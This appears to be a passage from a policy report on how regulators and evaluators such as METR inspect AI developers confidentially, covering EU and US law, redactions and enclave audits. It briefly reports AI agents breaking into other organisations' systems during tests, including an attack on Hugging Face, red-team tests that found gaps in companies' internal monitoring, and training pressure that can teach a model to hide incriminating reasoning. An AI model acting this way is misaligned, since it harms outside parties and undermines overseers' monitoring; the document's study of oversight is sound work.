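Companies may label too much as secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that claiming basic functions as proprietary can hinder the Act's transparency duties. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can require a company to justify its secrecy claim for each document or part of a document, provide a redacted version, and describe what it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not secret.

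The Commission may also disclose even confidential information if there is an overriding interest in doing so. It must warn the company, which has a week to object, and then give reasons in a formal decision that takes effect at least a week later. Margoni and King recommend something similar, but this procedure applies to documents in proceedings that may lead to a fine. The form for public training-data summaries has no such procedure, and they criticise it for leaving too many choices to developers and making individual datasets hard to identify.

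A developer facing a fine has a right to see the evidence, and some of it may be another company's secret. The Commission gives the developer the documents it relies on, with the secrets redacted. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file, much like material marked for attorneys' eyes only in a US lawsuit. If one of these advisers goes to work for the developer or a competitor during the investigation or within three years afterwards, both the adviser and the developer must report it. The regulation does not forbid the move.

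*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed similar rules in October 2026 for the AI systems it alone supervises and planned to adopt them by the end of the year.

None of these rules requires the AI Office to publish an evaluation. A company may ask the Commission to keep business secrets out of a published decision, so the public may learn that a developer broke a rule without seeing the evidence. If the AI Office finds no violation, it may have little to publish.

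### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks them among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over the leading models. Shortly before that date, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would use these powers had 36 staff.

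The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described two sets of questions in an interview with Euractiv, published in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they keep people or AI systems from stealing the weights, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

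The copyright questions went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. Axios reports that OpenAI has since said it publishes its summaries. A developer that ignores a request will receive a second one and can then be fined for not answering. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes that the Commission did not identify the recipients, so rights holders can't tell whether it has questioned a particular developer.

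The AI Office then began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act generally exempts research and testing of a model before the developer puts it on the market. If that exemption covers the incidents, an inspector may have no right to see an unreleased model, even one that has already caused damage outside the laboratory.

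*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. In early December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal proceedings within weeks, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

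So far the AI Office seems to have asked questions without compelling any developer to open a model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where these aren't enough. Dialogue is quick and needs few staff, but it leaves the AI Office dependent on what developers choose to say. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for instance about computing power and test results.

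### Auditors and researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU has more experience with confidential inspection of online platforms. The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Article 37 requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer the auditor's questions.

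The auditor must keep the company's information confidential, even after the audit, but confidentiality must not impair the audit. The company publishes the report and may remove confidential information. If it does, it must send the full report, including any damaging findings, to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where it is established, and give reasons for each removal.

The weakness of Article 37 is that the platform chooses its auditor. The firm may not sell the platform other audit-related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, but it still has a commercial reason to want next year's contract.

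Article 40 gives academic researchers a route that does not depend on the platform's choice. A researcher applies to a national regulator, and the regulator in the platform's home country, often Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, decides whether to demand the data. To qualify, researchers must:

- belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the work
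- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential
- need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, or how well the platform reduces them
- publish their results free of charge.

The last condition distinguishes vetted researchers from the other inspectors. The researchers must keep the data confidential but must also publish what they learn from it.

A platform that receives a demand has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend it. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, in particular trade secrets. It can't refuse outright, and its request must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the research equally well. The regulator decides within another 15 days. The DSA's preamble states that a platform's commercial interests should not lead it to refuse access to data that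 the research needs.

The Commission set out the details in a delegated act, a set of supplementary rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. The regulator chooses how researchers get access. For sensitive data, it can require a secure processing environment, where researchers can analyse the data but not take it away. Its operator has to record who accesses what and provide enough computing power for the project. Under a similar rule, *The New York Times* could have objected that OpenAI's two virtual machines were too weak for the search.

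Researchers have been able to apply for data since the delegated act took effect. The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a demand, so researchers are unlikely to have received any data this way before spring 2026.

The first penalty concerned a simpler duty, to let researchers use a platform's public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. X's terms had forbidden eligible researchers to scrape public posts. The investigation took two years, even though the Commission did not have to resolve any trade secret claim over private data. In October 2025 the Commission had also provisionally found that Meta and TikTok made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data.

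Researchers could use Article 40 to study a large search engine's AI features, but they would need to connect the 50,000 books to a systemic risk. Such risks include harm to fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property. A regulator might accept this argument for records of how often the AI answers reproduce pages from the books. It would be less likely to accept it for the whole training dataset, most of which is unrelated to those answers.

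### Redaction and federal testing in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They may redact information when necessary to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

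In the published version, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the concerns that justify the redaction allow. The developer must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 does not require it to send that text to anyone for review. The attorney general could presumably ask for the text in an investigation, but would first need to suspect from the developer's own description that a redaction was improper.

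Under SB 53, large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the state can learn about an unreleased model without making the information available to competitors. The office has no general power to check the summaries by inspecting the models.

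The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 gave regulators stronger inspection rights. Developers could publish their safety protocol with "appropriate redactions", including for trade secrets. On request, however, they had to show the attorney general and the state's homeland security division a version with only the redactions required by federal law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to replace much of it with wording closer to SB 53. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

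Neither state's law would help much with the 50,000 books. Both concern catastrophic risks, such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon, and a developer can comply fully without saying which novels it used.

At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with developers. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024. The companies have let it test versions with fewer safeguards and have told it how some of the safeguards work. The center cannot compel access, so a developer could end the arrangement or withhold material. Neither company has said that it gave the center its training data.

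Federal inspectors must also keep companies' trade secrets confidential. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses one without legal authority commits a crime and loses the job. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so a journalist can't get them by asking the agency. The centre can publish most freely about models whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 it released a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and it needed no agreement to evaluate them.

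In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to provide information for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law, and the law bars it from publishing the trade secrets it receives. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they test chatbots that act as companions. Congress could apply the same confidentiality rule if it let a federal agency inspect training data.

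### Source code in trade agreements

Governments have also limited their own right to demand source code. Many recent trade agreements forbid such demands because software companies feared that countries would require their code as a condition of market access and then pass it to local competitors. The exceptions for regulators vary between agreements.

| Agreement | What a government may not do | Main exceptions |
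|---|---|---|
| USMCA (United States, Mexico, Canada), Article 19.16 | Demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | A regulator or court may demand it for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure |
| CPTPP (Pacific countries and the UK), Article 14.17 | Demand source code as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Covers only mass-market software and not critical infrastructure; no specific exception for inspections |
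| EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement, Article 207 | Demand source code at all | Courts and tribunals, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the public's safety online |

Each agreement's general exceptions, such as those for public order, may also justify a demand for code. Each clause protects a company only if it comes from another party to the agreement. California could therefore require an American developer to show its code without breaching USMCA, but the same demand to a Canadian developer would have to fit an exception.

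USMCA gives regulators the clearest permission to inspect source code. The CPTPP has no equivalent, but a regulator that asks for code while investigating a product already on sale is arguably not making access a condition of sale. The EU-UK agreement could cause more difficulty for the AI Act. If a German authority used Article 74 to request the code of a London company's hiring tool, the EU would probably have to rely on the general exceptions and show that it needed the code, because discrimination in recruitment is not obviously a matter of public safety online.

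The dispute about private auditors arises because the exceptions mostly name public bodies. If Canada required every hiring tool to pass an audit by a licensed private firm that reads the source code, the audit would be a condition of sale for American tools. It would also be routine, whereas the USMCA exception refers to a "specific" investigation or inspection and to making the code available to "the regulatory body". Critics such as the legal scholar Kristina Irion, who wrote a 2021 study on the subject for German consumer organisations, warn that source-code clauses could obstruct outside scrutiny of AI. Supporters answer that regulators keep the access they need and that most audits can work without the code.

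Testing a hiring tool for bias seldom requires its code, but FST's fault was discovered only when an expert read its code. A government could reduce the legal risk by having the regulator order each inspection and appoint the private firm as its agent, as the Commission can under Article 92. This is easier to defend than a general duty to hire an auditor, but the regulator then has to decide which products to inspect.

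In October 2023 the United States stopped supporting a source-code clause in World Trade Organization negotiations, saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies. The source-code clause in USMCA still binds the United States.

None of this is likely to stop an inspector from looking for the 50,000 books, because training data and logs are not source code. Weights probably fall outside the clauses too, since they are not instructions that a programmer wrote, although a developer might argue that they express an algorithm. The clauses matter mainly for the programs that collected and filtered the data.

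## Voluntary access under confidentiality agreements

Several developers have voluntarily given outside evaluators access. Usually, the evaluator signs a nondisclosure agreement and sees material the public does not, while the developer decides what the evaluator will examine and may remove non-public information from the published report. METR describes the terms in many of its reports, so its engagements are a good guide to how these agreements work.

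### What the agreements settle

The scope of an access agreement determines which questions an evaluator can answer. In August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days to do the work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the agreement with OpenAI covered only the three subjects in the title. It left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI also defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July, although it has described related events in May and after 13 July.

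OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and arranged conversations with its staff. It also wrote its own report, which drew partly on their investigation. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and they were not tasked with confirming its claims, so their involvement does not amount to an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

Evaluators have had very different amounts of time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent from 12 August to 29 October 2026 assessing how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR's *Updates* also lists two three-week exercises. In one, a METR employee tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in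 the other, a METR employee and a Redwood employee tested OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, but confirming a company's estimate of its own progress usually takes longer than three weeks.

A redaction right can cover more than trade secrets. For METR's November 2026 assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, even a staffing figure or an embarrassing test result that no rival could use. Anthropic had more control when METR reviewed its report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, because it could veto publication of the whole review. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions only. Anthropic did let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

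METR takes no payment from developers for these assessments. Anthropic supplied free tokens for using its models, and METR used most of them for data analysis. METR can refuse fees because it has other funders, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A commercial audit firm would have to charge someone, most obviously the developer.

### METR's engagements compared

The table leaves out routine pre-release tests except the GPT-5 test, which shows what OpenAI redacted in 2025. Sato, a METR staff member, listed those redactions in reply to a reader and said they did not affect the conclusions.

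| Published | Developer and subject | What METR saw | What the public did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5 | Answers to a checklist; reasoning traces | Details of the checklist; longer extracts from the traces; some context on an interim report |
| October 2025 | Anthropic: sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted risk report; internal review; checklist answers; one employee interview | Checklist answers; estimates of computing power; details of training and data filtering |
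| March 2026 | Anthropic: sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 | Unredacted risk report; draft internal review; answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages of Anthropic's report; one detail in METR's review |
| May 2026 | Anthropic: automated research, February risk report | Additional non-public material | Much of the underlying evidence |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI: AI agents used inside the companies | The most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought | Non-public evidence that a company did not approve for release |
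| August 2026 | OpenAI: Hugging Face incident | About 1,300 transcripts; conversations with staff | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: effect of AI on the pace of its research | Internal data on training, computing power and benchmarks; forecasts; about fifteen interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: automated research, August risk report | Private version of the report; extensive internal data | Some redacted information, though METR describes whatever mattered to its conclusions |

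Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains that, in the exercise with four companies, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved the non-public evidence that METR could publish. The companies therefore got a full account of their own faults, regardless of how much they redacted from the public version.

Access has not grown steadily between engagements. METR had more access to Anthropic in autumn 2026 than in the year before, but the public saw a smaller share of the important evidence. The reason may be the question under review more than any change in Anthropic's attitude. Transcripts can show how an AI agent behaved without revealing how the developer trained it. But evidence about the speed of research consists largely of training data, computing budgets and forecasts, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

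### What private questions can uncover

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of how an evaluator uses non-public access. Anthropic had argued in its report that Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take autonomous actions that contribute to a catastrophe. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions behind that argument, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. METR published the list but could not publish the answers.

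In one answer, Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider with only the published text would have had no reason to ask for those details.

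METR also wanted to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model. Much of the review depended on Anthropic's honesty, although a false answer would have been risky because METR had asked Anthropic to show the document to its employees.

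Evaluators also improve a report before publication. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. Such revisions make the report more accurate but can hide how weak the first draft was. For its two reviews in early 2026, METR therefore published one version on the original report and another on the revised one.

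### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

Developers can redact their own reports as well as the evaluator's, and METR comments on both kinds of redaction. In 2025 Anthropic asked it to judge the redactions in the pilot report by four criteria:

- what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's interest in transparency
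- whether any of the removed information was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR applied the same criteria in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic had redacted five passages from its report on Opus 4.6, citing "intellectual property protection" for four of them and public safety for the fifth.

METR accepted the intellectual property labels on four redacted passages, because most of them contained what it would consider Anthropic's intellectual property. But it added that one of the four contained none and was only commercially sensitive. Accepting the label for that passage was generous, since a reader would assume from it that the passage contained intellectual property. The practical difference may be small, because much commercially sensitive information would meet the legal tests for a trade secret. METR would have preferred to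 label the fifth redaction "public safety and operational security".

METR found that publishing any of the five passages would have put Anthropic at some disadvantage without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little disadvantage. Overall, the redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

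METR made one change after Anthropic reviewed its text, rewording a minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. None of METR's main conclusions depended on the omitted detail. Anthropic had made no changes to the 2025 review, and METR regarded Anthropic's check of that review as a safeguard against leaks, not as approval of its conclusions.

This verdict does not cover the many things Anthropic told METR in private messages but left out of its report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published them. Unlike a redaction, this kind of omission leaves no mark that readers can see.

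In its May 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no specific redactions to comment on, but Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence in the report did not adequately establish this. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, an error that readers of the published summary could hardly have noticed.

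### How to read a redaction statement

METR now begins its reports on developers with a statement about redactions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions".

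METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed, so the table has to be vague in places.

Two other statements are milder. METR's report on the four companies says that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text noted it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that it describes every redaction that mattered. If the reader trusts METR, the statement on the four companies means that the published evidence is roughly what persuaded METR, so an outside expert can assess the argument, whereas the statement in the November assessment means that an expert can assess only part of that assessment's argument.

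The public part of the assessment relies on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that, by this measure, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate is about twice the earlier rate, and METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The redacted evidence therefore doesn't seem to have narrowed the estimate much, but it may have mattered more for METR's view of what comes next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow its research.

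METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish, which is a natural reading but goes slightly further than METR's statement. Another evaluator might have drawn weaker or stronger conclusions from the same files. Readers can learn from a redaction statement that the hidden evidence mattered, but not how convincing someone else would find it.

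Even so, METR's access let the public learn something it could not otherwise have found out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic evidently did not use its redaction right to suppress this criticism.

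None of the engagements in the table concerned copyright, but similar terms could limit what an audit of the 50,000 books disclosed. Suppose the auditor found 312 of them in the training data. The developer could redact both the number and the titles as non-public information. If it left the main conclusion unredacted, as Anthropic did, the auditor could still report that the developer's claim was false and that the developer had removed the evidence. Every author in the collection would then have grounds for suspicion without knowing whether their own book was among the 312. If the developer could also redact the conclusion, the public might learn only that an audit had taken place.

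### How METR keeps developers' secrets

An evaluator has to persuade developers that it will not leak what they show it. In February 2026 METR described its precautions. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers who work on an unreleased model may see its answers. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when they talk to someone who knows which company made it. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that denying that they have access to one model can reveal that they have access to another, and that betting on public prediction markets can give secrets away.

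The same policy requires METR's staff to base any comment about developers on public information alone, and to avoid sweeping judgments outside official communications. This protects the developer, but an employee who knows from private files that a company's public statement is misleading can correct it only in an official report, which the company may have a right to redact.

METR also withholds confidential material from some of its own staff. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, did not see the unredacted November assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argued from the public version and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The public evidence was enough for an informed reader to reach a firm view, but she could not check that view against the evidence METR's own team had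 found most informative.

Developers' fear of leaks has some basis. METR (2026) reported two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security. A developer could reasonably cite the May incident as a reason to have evaluators work only on the developer's machines.

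### Anthropic's reasons and Cotra's reply

Anthropic has arranged its latest cooperation with METR this way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees equipment and a workspace, and kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

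Anthropic says it limits what it publishes because some of the information is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. It still wants to be publicly accountable, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It aims for them to understand its systems about as well as it does. Anthropic also thinks evaluators should be independent and, in particular, should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

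For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR a narrower reason, that the redactions removed confidential information which could speed up other AI developers. This can be a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast has reason not to help any developer go faster. But withholding this information also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions which reason was decisive.

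In Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published six weeks before the November assessment, Cotra makes the case for disclosure. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify. Outside investigators should therefore produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but not that its scientific judgment was sound. She sees three benefits:

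- Developers could learn from one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is difficult to arrange privately between competitors.
- Scientists outside the industry, who gain less than company staff from faster progress, could take part in setting safety standards.
- Anyone could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one.

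Her first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting. Detailed information about how a company trains and monitors its models may help a competitor make its own models safer, but it may also help the competitor catch up. These effects are easier to separate for some subjects than for others. A company can probably describe how it checks its AI agents' actions without revealing much about training, but a chart of how much each training method improved a model reveals a lot. The November assessment needed evidence of that second kind.

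The third benefit is harder to dismiss. METR's readers have to take its reading of the redacted evidence on trust, as they would with an evaluator that had lower standards. METR has elsewhere published sharp criticism of Anthropic's reasoning, which gives some reassurance, but a new evaluator would have no such record. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Nobody outside the company can repeat an analysis of redacted data.

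Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible, because evaluators have limited time and must allow redactions to protect intellectual property. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident published their methods but not their prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader of their report can interpret the findings about as well as she can, which is not true of the November assessment.

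One compromise would be to show the redacted evidence to a few more people, such as the board committee in OpenAI's agreement with Transluce. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. This would not need Anthropic's consent, because a private confidentiality agreement generally does not protect documents from a congressional subpoena. The risk of publication would be greater, however, because Congress can release what it receives.

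### Access the developer can withdraw

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement whether or not other companies followed.

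In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, mainly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to turn down the audit.

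The comparison with banks supports Gyges. A bank that shut out its supervisor would be breaking the law and could lose its licence. If Anthropic ended METR's access, it would face bad publicity and perhaps anger from its own staff, but METR could not force it to restore access. METR also can't order the company to delay a model. Having more staff and no personal ties to Anthropic would not give METR these powers.

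Still, the criticism is a stronger argument against calling METR a check than against giving it access. METR's reviews have led Anthropic to correct its reports, and in November METR said that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold when it published the August risk report. Gyges wrote before that review came out. The review shows that an evaluator without legal power can publish an unwelcome finding, but it does not show what would happen if a finding threatened a product launch. In that case, an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to be cautious, and readers could not easily tell if it had been.

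Fixed terms would make access harder to withdraw. A contract could guarantee access for two years, require the developer to give notice and public reasons for ending it early, and let the evaluator publish a final report. The developer could still break the contract and pay damages, but it could not quietly let the arrangement lapse.

Governments have encouraged such arrangements without yet settling their terms. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, in which companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The deadline for hiring auditors is the end of December 2026. Anthropic's summary of the pledge includes no rule on what the auditor may see, what it must keep confidential, or what it may tell the public.

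As worded, the pledge would let a company hire an auditor who reports only to its own management. Evaluators may be able to get better terms in the meantime, since few organisations have the expertise and companies have only weeks left to hire one. The easiest term to get is probably the right to say that the developer redacted something and whether the redaction mattered, because this reveals no secret and METR has already obtained it from Anthropic.

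## Enclaves and cryptographic proofs: checking without revealing

METR's staff learn a developer's secrets and then have to keep them. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs let an auditor check a claim without learning the secrets. Evaluators have already used enclaves to test a commercial model, but researchers have proved how a model was trained only when the model was small.

### From the data room to the enclave

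The older arrangement is a supervised data room, which companies have long used to show confidential files to possible buyers. The auditor visits the developer's office or logs into a closed network and works on the developer's computer without internet access. Someone watches or records the work, and the developer checks any notes before the auditor can take them away. OpenAI's virtual machines for *The New York Times* were a data room of this kind.

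A data room stops auditors from taking files away, but not from remembering what they read. The developer can also see which books the auditors search for. The auditors, in turn, have to trust a machine that the developer controls, which might hold an edited copy of the data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is often no third party that both sides trust, because the work requires both specialised knowledge of AI training and strong security.

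A secure enclave uses hardware to solve most of these problems. It is an area of a processor that isolates code and data from everyone, including whoever operates the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and can produce a remote attestation, a signed statement that lets a distant party check what code the enclave is running.

### An enclave audit step by step

An audit of the 50,000 books could combine the procedures in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) and in *Attestable Audits* by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025):

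1. The developer and the auditor agree on a question, e.g. how many of the books are in the dataset. The developer supplies a mock dataset with the same format but invented contents, and the auditor uses it to write and test a search program.
2. Both sides read the program and approve it. The developer makes sure that it outputs only the agreed count.
3. One of them rents a suitable machine, perhaps from a cloud provider, and starts an enclave with the approved program.
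4. The processor calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that nobody should be able to extract. Each side compares the hash with that of the approved program and verifies the signature.
5. The enclave creates a pair of keys and publishes one of them. The developer uses the public key to send the training data in encrypted form, and the auditor uses it to send fingerprints of the books. Only this enclave can decrypt them.
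6. The program runs, and the enclave releases the count with a second signed statement, which ties the count to the hashes of the program, the dataset and the list of books. The enclave then shuts down without keeping any data.

The second statement lets others check that the count came from that program and that dataset, even if they trust neither side. In the design of Schnabl and colleagues, these statements go into a public log. In the same design, an enclave that runs the model for customers can attach the audit result to each answer, so customers know they are using the version the auditor tested.

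### Trials with GPT-2, Gemini and Llama

The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, software for analysing data that another organisation holds. In 2024 it tested an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a very small trial with public stand-ins for the secrets. GPT-2, a model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's own model, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and used an Nvidia H100, the first graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models) to support enclaves.

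The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the test. Trask and colleagues cite a figure that the GPU enclave slows computation by less than 5%, so they think the approval process is what needs improving. Approval would presumably take much longer with real secrets and lawyers. The researcher running the test could also see the model's full architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for an unreleased model.

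Evaluators first used the method on a commercial model in August 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. Neither could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. Google DeepMind (2026) says that contracts and a practice of not logging had long kept outsiders' test prompts confidential, and presents the enclave as an additional technical safeguard. The enclaves ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on the hardware to keep the prompts and answers hidden from Google.

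Schnabl and colleagues published more detailed costs. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, in a type of enclave on Amazon's cloud. This type cannot use a GPU and has little memory, so they compressed the model's weights to four bits each. They used 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge score |
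|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores without an enclave, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without an enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave was about a hundred times slower than the GPU. The paper's introduction says the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but the prices in the table give about 48 times. The lower figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from not using a GPU, and the enclave itself roughly doubles the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as five times with a GPU that supports enclaves.

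The compressed model also gave fewer correct answers, so auditing it is not quite the same as auditing the product. An optional step in the protocol at least proves that the compressed model came from the full one.

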